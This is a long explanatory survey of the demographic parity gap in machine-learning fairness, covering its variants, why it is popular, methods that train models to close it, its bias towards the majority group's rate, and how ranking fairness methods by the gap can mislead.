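The normalised version's denominator depends on the overall selection rate, so a fairness method that changes how many people the model selects also changes the scale. The formula also gives the wrong scale when the protected group is favoured. If the bank gave all 900 loans to the protected group, the plain difference would be −1 and the formula would return −9, although Žliobaitė gives −1 as the limit. To get −1, the user has to swap the two groups' shares in the denominator.

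Žliobaitė accepted the plain difference for data where both the groups and the decisions are close to balanced, but warned against using any of these measures alone. She advised analysts to first divide people into sets with similar qualifications and then compare the groups within each set, as one might divide the ten job applicants by job type.

Most later researchers followed only part of this advice. Hort and colleagues repeat the warning about ratios, but their list of popular metrics leaves out the normalised difference and starts with the plain difference, calculated over everyone at once.

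### Reasons for keeping the plain difference

The plain difference probably became more common than the normalised difference because it is simpler. It takes one subtraction, while Žliobaitė conceded that the normalised version is harder to compute and that this might limit its use outside research. Simplicity does not explain why the plain difference also became more common than equal opportunity and equalized odds, which are nearly as simple. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) list ease of calculation as a feature of all three measures, since each is calculated directly from counts of correct and incorrect decisions.

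Researchers have also pointed out that demographic parity needs no true outcomes. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) calls such metrics practically useful because one often cannot evaluate a model's accuracy beforehand. That is a good reason for a bank or an auditor to use demographic parity, but it explains much less about its use in research papers. Datasets such as Adult and COMPAS include a recorded outcome for every person, so researchers who use them can quickly calculate equal opportunity too.

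Whether to trust the recorded outcomes mattered more in early research. Kamishima and colleagues note that requiring independence implies that these outcomes may be unfair, whereas Hardt and colleagues' criteria assume that they are fair. Calders and Verwer started from biased records, so independence suited their problem.

Timing probably helped as well, though this is an inference. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in 2016, six years after Calders and Verwer's paper. Of the measures of overall disparity in Žliobaitė's 2015 survey, only one compared predictions with true outcomes, and it was originally a criterion, not a measure. For several years, researchers who wanted to measure group fairness had few options besides different ways of comparing selection rates.

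Once some papers had used the difference, later authors had a reason to use it too. For example, *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024), which reports experiments on apartment rentals and credit risk, justifies using demographic parity by noting that other studies of the same datasets had used it. The popularity of early methods also encourages authors to use the difference. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of 95 software engineering studies, found that the fairness method they mentioned most often was reweighing, one of the techniques in Kamiran and Calders's paper. Anyone who wants to show an improvement on reweighing has an incentive to report the difference, since reweighing was designed to reduce it.

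Some authors also believe that the law requires parity. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* states that various national and regional laws mandate it for rentals and credit. That is doubtful. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but it does not require them to lend to equal shares of each group. Courts that compare selection rates do not necessarily subtract one from the other, and Žliobaitė notes that US courts use the ratio. Even if the belief is mistaken, it may have influenced what people measure.

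Finally, the difference is convenient for designing methods to reduce it. Kamiran and Calders's relabelling technique uses the difference to calculate how many training labels to swap. For the ten applicants, it swaps one man's label and one woman's. The mean-score gap changes smoothly with the scores, so a training algorithm can lower it gradually, whereas a ratio becomes unstable when the rate in the denominator is near zero. This convenience probably encouraged adoption, but that is an inference from the mathematics, not a reason these authors gave.

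### From papers to toolkits

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues brought the difference into a new line of research called fair representation learning. They trained a model to re-describe each person in a way that hides the person's group but keeps other useful information. Žliobaitė lists their paper among those that used the difference. Zhao and Gordon also used it, by then called the "demographic parity gap", when they studied the limits of fair representation learning in 2019.

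The 2013 paper also introduced a measure called consistency, which compares each person's result with the results of the people most similar to them. It never became as widely used. Hort and colleagues found consistency in four papers and the opposite measure, inconsistency, in one. Consistency requires a way to decide who is similar to whom, and it can miss blatant discrimination. Žliobaitė imagines a segregated town where all the white residents live in one neighbourhood and everyone else lives in another, and the lender knows only each person's address. If the lender accepts everyone in the first neighbourhood and refuses everyone in the second, all residents get the same result as their neighbours, so consistency is perfect even though the difference in selection rates is 1.

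Software then made the difference available to people who had never read these papers. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018 and Microsoft announced Fairlearn in 2020, and both include a function for it. A 2018 FAccT tutorial on a smaller library, *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, uses the mean difference to measure discrimination in a set of credit records. The tutorial's code imports the measure in a single line, and the library prints a confidence interval by default.

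The toolkits supply methods as well as measures. In March 2023, Hort and colleagues found that AI Fairness 360 implemented methods from 13 publications, Fairlearn from four and themis-ml from three. Ten of the 15 most-cited papers in their survey had methods implemented in one of these toolkits. A researcher can therefore load a dataset, run several published methods and compare their gaps without writing any of the formulas.

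Developers outside research appear to use the libraries in a similar way. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined public code repositories that use fairness toolkits. The repositories built for a specific application checked for bias only with group measures or ordinary performance measures, and none used the individual fairness measures that the toolkits also provide.

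This makes it plausible that the toolkits helped spread the difference, but they cannot explain why it became more common than other group measures. AI Fairness 360 also has functions for the impact ratio, equal opportunity and average odds, and each is as easy to call. The timing is weak evidence at best, because Hort and colleagues found 20 papers from 2017 and 46 from 2018, so the field was already growing quickly when the first of the two big toolkits came out.

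### How common the difference is

The best evidence of how popular the difference is comes from Hort and colleagues, who collected 341 publications on reducing bias in classifiers, 324 of which included experiments, and recorded the fairness metrics in each.

| Measure | Papers | Share of the 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 136 | 42% |
| Equal opportunity | 91 | 28% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 60 | 19% |
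| Equalized odds | 51 | 16% |
| Difference in false positive rates | 38 | 12% |
| Difference in accuracy | 29 | 9% |

The survey's running text gives slightly different figures, 90 for equal opportunity and 52 for equalized odds, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. The shares overlap because papers often use more than one metric.

The difference is the most common metric, appearing in 50% more papers than equal opportunity. But it is absent from 58% of the 324 papers, so the count does not support calling it the "de facto standard" if that means the measure nearly everyone reports when testing for fairness. The papers use 109 different metrics in total.

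Han and colleagues made the narrower claim that the gap is the de facto way to measure demographic parity, and the counts support it. Between 136 and 196 papers measured demographic parity by a difference or a ratio, depending on how many used both, and at least 69% of them used the difference. Hort and colleagues found only one paper that used a disparity averaged over many thresholds rather than measured at a single one.

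The survey covers papers that propose or test ways of reducing bias in tabular data, with the last search in July 2022. It excludes methods tested only on images or text. Later reviews have smaller counts and use different categories, but they give some idea of what has happened since.

Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from January 2023 to early March 2024 that measured the fairness of a model. Equal opportunity and demographic parity were nearly tied, appearing in 11 and 10 studies, though these counts combine differences and ratios. The counts were also close among the 95 studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, where average odds appeared in 26, the difference in selection rates and related measures in 25, and equal opportunity in 24. Average odds averages the gap between the groups among people who have the favourable outcome and the gap among people who lack it.

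On this evidence, the difference's share has hardly changed from 42%. Of the 56 studies that examined group fairness, 23 (41%) used the difference or a related measure. The share is lower across all 95 studies, at 25 (26%), because many of them did not study group fairness.

The metrics used alongside the difference may be more informative. In the software review, 21 of the 25 studies that used the difference also used average odds, and the other four used neither average odds nor equal opportunity. Eight of the ten studies that used demographic parity in Barr and colleagues' review also measured equal opportunity. In these samples, the difference is usually part of a standard set of metrics, which makes it a weaker default than if it were the only metric that mattered.

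Authors still sometimes read the difference very literally. *Comparing Methods for Bias Mitigation in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it alongside equal opportunity and false positive rates, and states that a smaller difference means a fairer model whatever the underlying rates are. By that rule, a bank that lends to nobody is perfectly fair, because its approval rate is zero for every group. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on automated hiring tools, is more careful. It lists the difference among measures researchers have used extensively, but warns that the measure does not ensure equal error rates and may encourage a model to ignore relevant information.

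In medicine, the difference is not the default. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* names equal opportunity and equalized odds as the most common choices for clinical prediction. Two reviews of attempts to reduce bias point the same way:

| Review | Studies counted | Studies using demographic parity measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* | 35 | 9 |
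| *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, on health records | 12 | 3 |

Nine of the 12 studies of health records compared error rates or similar measures that need the true outcome, probably because the conditions that favoured the difference apply less in medicine. Hospitals often find out whether a patient had the disease, and diseases really are more common in some groups than in others. A breast cancer screening model that flagged equal shares of men and women would have a gap of zero but be of little use.

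## Training models to close the gap

A bank that wants a smaller demographic parity gap can change the records it trains on, the training itself, or the way it turns scores into decisions. The common methods push different quantities towards zero, so a model can be equal by one method's measure and still unequal by another's.

| Method | What it changes | What it pushes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and reweighing | The training records | The difference in base rates within those records |
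| Separate thresholds | The decisions | The thresholded gap |
| Penalty | The quantity that training minimises | Usually the mean-score gap |
| Constraint | The set of models that training may choose from | The thresholded gap |
| Adversary | The training, through a second model | All dependence between score and group |

### Changing the training data

Relabelling rests on the idea that a model trained on records without a gap will make decisions without much of one. Kamiran and Calders first train an ordinary classifier and use its scores to rank people. They then change labels in pairs. The highest-scoring refused person in the disadvantaged group becomes "accepted", and the lowest-scoring accepted person in the other group becomes "refused". The number of pairs needed is:

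pairs = gap × size of group A × size of group B ÷ total number of people

The example has ten job applicants, five men and five women, and a gap of 0.40, so the number of swaps needed is 0.40 × 5 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1. The woman whose label changes to accepted is a native high-school graduate who applied for an education job and has a score of 0.40. The man whose label changes to rejected is a non-native healthcare applicant with a high-school education and a score of 0.69. After the swap, three of the five men and three of the five women are accepted, and the total is still six.

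Reweighing makes some records count more than others without changing their labels. A record's weight is the share of people who would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. For example, if half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, accepted women would make up 30% of applicants under independence. If they actually make up 20%, each of them gets a weight of 1.5.

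| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Refused women | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Refused men | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex is accepted. For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate or delete records in the same proportions. One version, preferential sampling, duplicates and deletes the records closest to the boundary between acceptance and refusal.

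These methods remove the gap from the training labels, but they don't check the finished model. If long working hours predict acceptance and men work longer hours, a model trained on the balanced records can still select more men. In one test on Adult, a decision tree trained on unaltered records had a gap of 0.165. Deleting the sex column produced a gap of 0.167, while preferential sampling reduced it to 0.033 and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%.

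### What closing the gap costs

Kamiran and Calders also worked out how much accuracy any method must give up. They start from a perfect classifier and look for the most accurate classifier with a smaller gap. If the number of favourable decisions stays fixed, the answer is:

accuracy lost = 2 × A's share of the population × B's share × gap removed

For the bank with 100 loans, the two shares are 0.5 and the gap is 0.20, so closing the gap lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10 points. A direct count gives the same result. The bank denies loans to 10 people in A who would have repaid and gives them to 10 people in B who will not. Each group then has 50 loans, and 20 of the 200 decisions are wrong, the minimum under Zhao and Gordon's proof. The loss is proportional to the reduction in the gap, so closing half the gap lowers accuracy by 5 points.

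If the bank can change the number of loans, the loss in accuracy is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the gap removed. This is also 10 points if the groups are the same size, but if they are not, the loss is smaller than it would be with a fixed number of loans.

Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcomes. Kamiran and Calders concede that this goal is debatable when a biased process produced the records. They keep it because any alternative would require assumptions about which records are wrong.

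Closing the gap lowers accuracy less for a real model than for a perfect one, because some of the decisions that change were already wrong. When decisions are changed at random within each group, Kamiran and Calders multiply the perfect model's loss by (2 × accuracy − 1). The bank's 80%-accurate model, with its gap of 0.12, would lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Counting the bank's applicants gives a loss of 4.3 points, because 86% of the changed decisions were right, while the formula assumes 80%.

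If a model produces scores, developers can better choose which decisions to change. Suppose the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.5. For an applicant with a score of 0.51, lending has a 49% chance of being a mistake and refusing has a 51% chance, so switching from lending to refusing adds only 0.02 expected mistakes. For an applicant with a score of 0.95, the same switch adds 0.90. In general, changing the decision for someone with a score of p adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes.

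Suppose the bank has to move ten loans from A to B. The ten lowest-scoring borrowers in A have scores from 0.51 to 0.60, and the ten highest-scoring refused applicants in B have scores from 0.49 down to 0.40, both in steps of 0.01. Moving all ten loans adds 2.2 expected mistakes among the 200 applicants, which lowers expected accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The perfect predictor's scores were all 0 or 1, so every changed decision added a full mistake.

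Each loan the bank moves adds more expected mistakes than the one before, from 0.04 for the first to 0.40 for the tenth, because the later changes affect people the model is more certain about. Kamiran and Calders expected this pattern but did not prove it. They tested it on the Adult dataset with three kinds of classifier, and choosing people by score reduced accuracy considerably less than choosing them at random.

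### Separate thresholds for each group

After moving the ten loans, the bank is in effect using two thresholds, one just above 0.60 for A and one at 0.40 for B. Picking a threshold for each group so that the selection rates match is the simplest way to close the gap in a finished model. The thresholded gap at those thresholds goes to zero, but the mean-score gap stays the same because the scores don't change.

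Setting a separate threshold for each group is also the most accurate way to close the gap, according to a proof in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017). Suppose the bank has decided to select 50% of each group. It makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the half of each group most likely to repay, because any other rule with the same selection rates must refuse someone in favour of an applicant from the same group who is less likely to repay. To find the thresholds, Lipton and colleagues rank people by how much changing the decision about them would reduce the disparity per unit of accuracy lost, then change decisions in that order.

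The proof assumes that the scores are the true probabilities. If a model is too simple or trained on too little data, its scores are not the true probabilities, and another method can do better.

The bigger obstacle is that the bank must know each applicant's group and treat the groups differently on purpose. Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid this, partly because an organisation might be legally accountable for such decisions. They also thought it contradictory to use the sensitive attribute to make decisions independent of it. The other methods use the attribute only during training.

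### Adding the gap to the loss

Most modern models learn in small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the true outcomes, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. The penalty method adds the gap to this number:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × mean-score gap

The designer chooses the weight λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it allows more prediction error in exchange for closer group averages. Designers often train several models with different values of λ and choose among them.

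The thresholded gap is hard to use in this formula. A tiny adjustment to the parameters shifts every score a little but usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gap stays the same and doesn't indicate how to reduce it. The mean-score gap responds to every adjustment. With four applicants in each group and a higher average in A, lowering one A applicant's score by 0.04 narrows the gap by 0.01, whether the score falls from 0.99 to 0.95 or from 0.51 to 0.47. Only the second change affects a decision at a threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm can reduce the penalty without changing any decisions.

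Researchers still use several versions of this penalty. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) calls the absolute difference between the groups' average predictions the most used version. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it as a comparison method for models that pick out an object in an image. The score there is the average predicted probability, with no threshold applied. The calculation covers only the small batch of images in each training step, so sampling error tends to inflate the penalty.

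*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) penalizes the square of the mean-score gap. A squared penalty weakens as the gap shrinks, so a fixed weight tends to leave a small gap. This isn't a problem here because the aim was to create 1,650 models with many different gaps and test how well an auditor could estimate them. Some models had a negative weight, which rewards a larger gap.

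Two other papers compare groups' average log-odds, the raw outputs that many models convert into scores. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a score of 0.5. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) penalizes the squared differences between groups in one of its baselines. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction*, use a similar penalty for models that learn from a continuous stream of data.

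Two groups with equal average log-odds can still differ in their average scores and in the share of people selected at a threshold. Suppose four people in one group all have log-odds of 0, and four in another have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0, but their average scores are 0.50 and 0.44, and selecting scores of at least 0.5 picks everyone in the first group and one person in the second. Shi and colleagues warn that lowering their penalty does not necessarily lower the gap in decisions, and they measure that gap separately.

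*FairProp* (2026) replaces the penalty with an exact requirement for graph neural networks, which make predictions about people partly from their connections to others. During training, the method forces the average internal representation (the list of numbers from which the network calculates a prediction) to be the same for both groups. When the prediction is a quantity rather than a yes or no, this brings the gap between the groups' average predictions to zero.

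Averages are harder to compare when the sensitive attribute is a quantity such as age, because there may be only a few people at each value. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, train a second model to estimate the main model's average prediction at each value. They penalise the variance of those averages and update the second model as the main model changes. With two groups of equal size, the variance is a quarter of the squared mean-score gap, so the method generalises the usual penalty on that gap. They also defend equal averages as a goal. An organisation may want average salary recommendations to be comparable across groups without needing the whole distributions to match, and the stricter requirement can reduce accuracy.

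### Setting a limit on the gap

With a penalty on the gap, the designer finds out only after training how large a gap remains. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) lets the designer set a limit instead. The method looks for the most accurate classifier in which every group's selection rate is within a chosen distance of the overall rate. These are rates of yes-or-no decisions, so the method limits the thresholded gap. With two groups of equal size, a distance of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.02.

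The method avoids the difficulty with small steps by turning the limit into penalties and rewards. If the current model selects too many people from A, the algorithm adds a penalty for selecting anyone in A and a reward for selecting anyone in B. It then uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best model under those terms. It raises the penalty if A's selection rate is still too high and lowers it if B's rate has become too high.

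Suppose a mistaken decision has a loss of 1, and the surcharge for lending in A and the discount for lending in B are both 0.10. Lending to someone in A who has a probability p of repaying has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.10, while refusing has an expected loss of p. Lending therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 0.55 in A, and when p is above 0.45 in B. The constraint has much the same effect as separate thresholds if the model takes each applicant's group as an input. Otherwise, the learning algorithm has to use other characteristics that distinguish people in B from people in A.

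The method produces a mixture of the models from successive rounds and draws one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the mixture comes close to the lowest error possible within the limit, apart from sampling error. The drawback is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions. For users who want a single fixed model, they suggest trying a range of surcharges and choosing the best result, though that model will be somewhat less accurate or keep less closely to the limit. This search is practical with two groups, but the computation it needs grows quickly with more.

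Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Separate thresholds almost eliminated the gap but sometimes produced more errors than constrained training did at a similar gap. This is consistent with the proof by Lipton and colleagues, because the thresholds were applied to scores that only estimated the true probabilities and came from a model trained without regard to fairness. Nearly all the methods greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on a Dutch census dataset, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

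### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two models at once. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as a person's income bracket. The adversary predicts the person's group from the predictor's output. Training rewards the predictor for accurate predictions and penalises it when the adversary is correct.

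If no adversary can predict the group from the score better than chance, the score contains no information about the group. Selection rates then match at every threshold, a condition called strong demographic parity. It implies that both versions of the gap are zero, and it is stricter than requiring a zero gap under either version.

What adversarial training achieves depends on what the adversary can detect. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.5, while half of group B has 0.1 and the other half has 0.9, so both groups average 0.5. An adversary that can learn that middling scores belong to A will be right every time, but one that can learn only that higher scores make one group more likely will find nothing. A logistic regression on the score is an adversary of the second kind. It provably does no better than guessing if and only if the two averages are equal, so training against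 it closes only the gap in mean scores.

Some methods replace the adversary with a formula for statistical dependence, such as mutual information. Petrulionyte and colleagues group these with adversarial training as methods that push towards full independence. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) has the same aim, and uses strong demographic parity because two groups can have identical averages but different distributions. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) also requires the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups. The mean-score gap is therefore a common but not universal training target.

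### How group-blind training uses proxies

A model that does not receive an applicant's group must give the same score to any two applicants whose other data are the same. It can raise women's selection rate, for example, only by favouring characteristics that are more common among women. Men with those characteristics also benefit, and women without them are disadvantaged.

Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Past employers hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers hired far more men. The records also included hair length, which did not affect hiring but was greater on average for women. An ordinary model used only experience and selected women at 26% of the rate for men. The researchers then applied a group-blind method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between group and score. Women's selection rate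 rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

The new model closed the gap by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience that the ordinary model would have accepted, and it accepted some long-haired men the ordinary model would have rejected. It no longer ranked candidates of the same sex by experience.

Employers would not normally give a hiring model data on hair length, so Lipton and colleagues looked for the same effect in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, half of which they used for testing. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining data, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but group-blind training still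 relied on them as clues to gender. The resulting model rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other data resembled those of male applicants.

Five people is a small number in a test set of about 4,500, but the method is meant to help women, and it left these five worse off. With separate thresholds, the organisation can avoid this by requiring that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision.

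The researchers also compared the two approaches on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group-blind training | Separate thresholds, same accuracy as group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee turnover | 65% | 69% | 100% |
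| Customer turnover | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Group-blind training moved the ratio in the wrong direction on two datasets, and on the credit data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. These results are weak evidence about group-blind training in general, since the experiments used only one method, which relies on an approximation. The proof is stronger evidence because it shows that no group-blind method can be more accurate, at the same selection rates, than separate thresholds for each group based on the true probabilities.

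When the other data reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can infer each person's group and reproduce the separate thresholds exactly. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly. They also point out that group-blind methods give developers a bad incentive to add data that predict the group, since this can improve the results even if those data have nothing to do with the outcome.

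### The tilt towards the majority

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates but does not determine whether they are high or low. When one group is larger, maximizing accuracy determines the level. Suppose the bank has a perfect predictor and can make as many loans as it likes. There are 160 applicants from A and 40 from B, and the base rates are still 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

| Selection rate in both groups | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Total |
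|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The solution with the fewest mistakes leaves A alone and moves B's selection rate to A's base rate. B is the smaller group, so each changed decision shifts its selection rate further. With 100 applicants in each group, all three rows would have a total of 20.

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove a general version. They assume that one group makes up more than half the population, that a person's data and group fully determine the outcome, and that training can choose any decision rule. If the gap must be zero, the most accurate rule selects every group at the majority's base rate. If the rule may have a gap of up to g, and the majority's share is ½ + δ, then with two groups and yes-or-no decisions:

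distance of each group's selection rate from the majority's base rate ≤ (1 + 1/(2δ)) × g

With a majority of 80% and a gap of 0.02, every group's selection rate is within about 0.05 of the majority's base rate. With a majority of 55% and the same gap, the limit is much looser, at 0.22. The result extends to uncertain outcomes if the data meet a further condition. A weaker version, which holds on average across groups, applies to penalties based on mutual information and similar measures.

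To test the prediction, Lei and colleagues drew samples in which one group made up 80%. White defendants were the minority in the COMPAS sample, and women were the minority in the Adult sample. They trained a neural network normally and then with a penalty on a smoothed estimate of the thresholded gap. The table shows the share of each group that received the favourable prediction, which was no reoffending in COMPAS and a high income in Adult.

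| | COMPAS, majority | COMPAS, minority | Adult, majority | Adult, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.0% | 74.7% | 26.0% | 7.7% |
| With the penalty | 46.3% | 49.0% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| With the penalty and the proposed remedy | 61.6% | 62.5% | 16.6% | 15.4% |

The penalty barely changed the majority's rate but moved the minority's rate almost all the way to it. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points in both cases, so neither the accuracy nor the gap would have shown that nearly all the change was in one group. The effect was stronger in a test on celebrity photographs, where the model predicted gender and the sensitive attribute was blond or non-blond hair. The share of the non-blond minority classified as female rose from 57.3% to 98.8%.

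A further experiment divided records from Adult among four organisations that trained a shared model. Women made up 80% of the data at the first organisation and 20% at the others. Without a fairness method, the shared model was 82.5% accurate on the first organisation's data. Training it to close the gap reduced that to 74.8%, while a gap-closing model trained by the first organisation alone reached 79.0%, so an organisation in that position would do better not to take part.

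Lei and colleagues propose changing the groups' weights during training. At each step, the algorithm shifts weight towards the group that makes the total loss larger, within a set distance of the groups' real shares. The model therefore has to perform well even when the majority has less weight. In both samples, this method brought the two groups' rates together near the midpoint of their original rates and lowered accuracy by less than one further point. In the four-organisation experiment, it raised the first organisation's accuracy from 74.8% to 79.3%, but also widened that organisation's gap from 0.022 to 0.041.

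The theorem is about the number of mistaken decisions, whereas most models train on smoother measures of error. Lei and colleagues also could not check its condition for uncertain outcomes on their data. The experiments still show the same pattern, but the researchers chose the samples so that majorities made up 80%. The tilt should be weaker when groups are closer in size. A fixed number of loans also limits it, because the common selection rate must then equal the overall rate. If the bank with 160 and 40 applicants keeps its original 112 loans, that rate is 0.56.

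A tilt towards the majority's rate does not always favour the majority. In COMPAS, the penalty removed about a third of the minority's favourable predictions, and the remedy restored about half of those. In Adult, the penalty tripled the share of women predicted to have a high income, and the remedy cut that share from 22.7% to 15.4%.

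## Comparing methods by their gap

Some fairness methods never train on the demographic parity gap. For example, reweighing balances the training records, and adversarial training is designed to hide each person's group. But researchers often compare the finished models by their gaps, so the gap still influences which settings they choose and which methods they recommend.

### Tuning, curves and winners

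Most fairness methods have a setting that trades accuracy for equality, such as the weight λ on a penalty. A researcher tries several values, measures the accuracy and the gap of each resulting model on test data, and plots one against the other. Doing the same for another method gives a second curve. One method dominates another if it is at least as accurate at every gap and more accurate at some. The table shows two imaginary methods.

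| Gap | Accuracy of method M | Accuracy of method N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 82% |

M is better for a bank that would accept a gap of 0.10, and N is better for a bank that wants a gap of 0.02. A paper that reported only the top or bottom row would make one method look like the clear winner.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, drew curves of this kind from 27,568 training runs. (Han also led the work on *Retiring ΔDP*.) They plotted accuracy and a similar performance measure against the gap and against the thresholded gap averaged over all thresholds. The best method overall was HSIC, a penalty that reduces the statistical dependence between predictions and groups. It performed best even though it does not train on the gap, which was one of the measures used to compare the methods. HSIC did less well on images than on tabular data.

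### Goodhart's law

Choosing methods in this way is risky if a model can have a small gap and still be unfair. Goodhart's law, as Strathern worded it in 1997, describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. Central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets because those measures were related to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down.

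*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If large discrepancies are common enough, the models with the best scores get them mostly because of the discrepancy. This condition is hard to check for the demographic parity gap because there is no agreed measure of fairness to compare it with.

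Applied to the gap, the argument has three premises:

1. Researchers use the gap to decide which methods succeed.
2. A model's gap can shrink without the model becoming fairer.
3. Searching for small gaps turns up models of this kind.

If all three are true, researchers will come to favour methods that produce small gaps over methods that produce fair decisions, even if nobody intends it.

### How much depends on the gap

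Hort and colleagues' survey, which covers papers up to July 2022, shows that the usual test was narrow. The percentages are shares of the surveyed papers that include experiments.

| Practice | Figure |
|---|---|
| Used only one fairness metric | 45% |
| Tested on the Adult census data | 77% |
| Tested on COMPAS | 51% |
| Tried the method on only one type of model | 70% |
| Average number of fairness metrics | 2 |
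| Average number of datasets | 2.7 |

Many papers also did not compare their method with any other fairness method. The share was 44% for methods that change the training data, 36% for changes to the training process, and 31% for changes to a finished model or its decisions. The most common baseline was the original model, before any attempt to make it fairer, and a method can beat that baseline just by lowering the chosen metric. Only 13 papers included a random baseline, although changing decisions at random can also close the gap.

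These figures show that many comparisons could depend on a single metric, but that metric was not always the demographic parity gap. A paper with only one metric might have used equal opportunity or something rarer. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe hundreds of papers that tried to improve on a 2016 method for equalized odds, so a large part of the field was comparing methods by a different metric.

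More recent work is mixed. *Comparing Methods for Bias Mitigation in Graph Neural Networks* treats a smaller gap as fairer in every case. But most of the studies in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* that used the gap also used average odds, so a method that did badly on average odds would have been less likely to rank first. The first premise is therefore true of some papers but not of the whole field.

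### Small gaps in unfair models

A model can have a small gap and still treat one group badly. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) simulated an algorithm whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but the difference in selection rates did not.

A bank could produce the same result. Suppose half the applicants in each group would repay, and the bank judges 95% of group A correctly but only 25% of group B, with equal error rates for repayers and non-repayers within each group. It selects 95% of the repayers and 5% of the non-repayers in A, and 25% of the repayers and 75% of the non-repayers in B. That is half of each group, so the gap is zero, even though the bank's decisions about B are less accurate than coin tosses.

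Someone who defines fairness as equal selection rates would call this bank fair but incompetent. On that view, the second premise is true only where the gap fails to detect a departure from parity. For everyone else, it matters how often real fairness methods lower the gap without making decisions fairer. The hiring model that favoured long hair is one example, but it came from simulated records.

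An experiment with pupils' results gives some evidence on the other side. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 pupils that contains both the pupils' actual results and other people's guesses about them. They trained models on the guesses, which they assumed were more biased. Reducing the disparity made the models less accurate when measured against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when measured against the actual results.

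The methods that did best on the usual curve did worse against the actual results. The accuracy figures were misleading, so a researcher with only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method. These findings come from a single small dataset, and the actual results may also reflect some bias.

### What a search for small gaps finds

A search for the smallest gap can mislead through chance alone. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a model, and each selects 30% of group A and 25% of group B in the full population, a true gap of 0.05. The researcher tests each version on a different random sample of 1,000 people from each group, so each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.02. On average, the smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 0.014. Reporting only that version would make the gap look less than a third of its real size.

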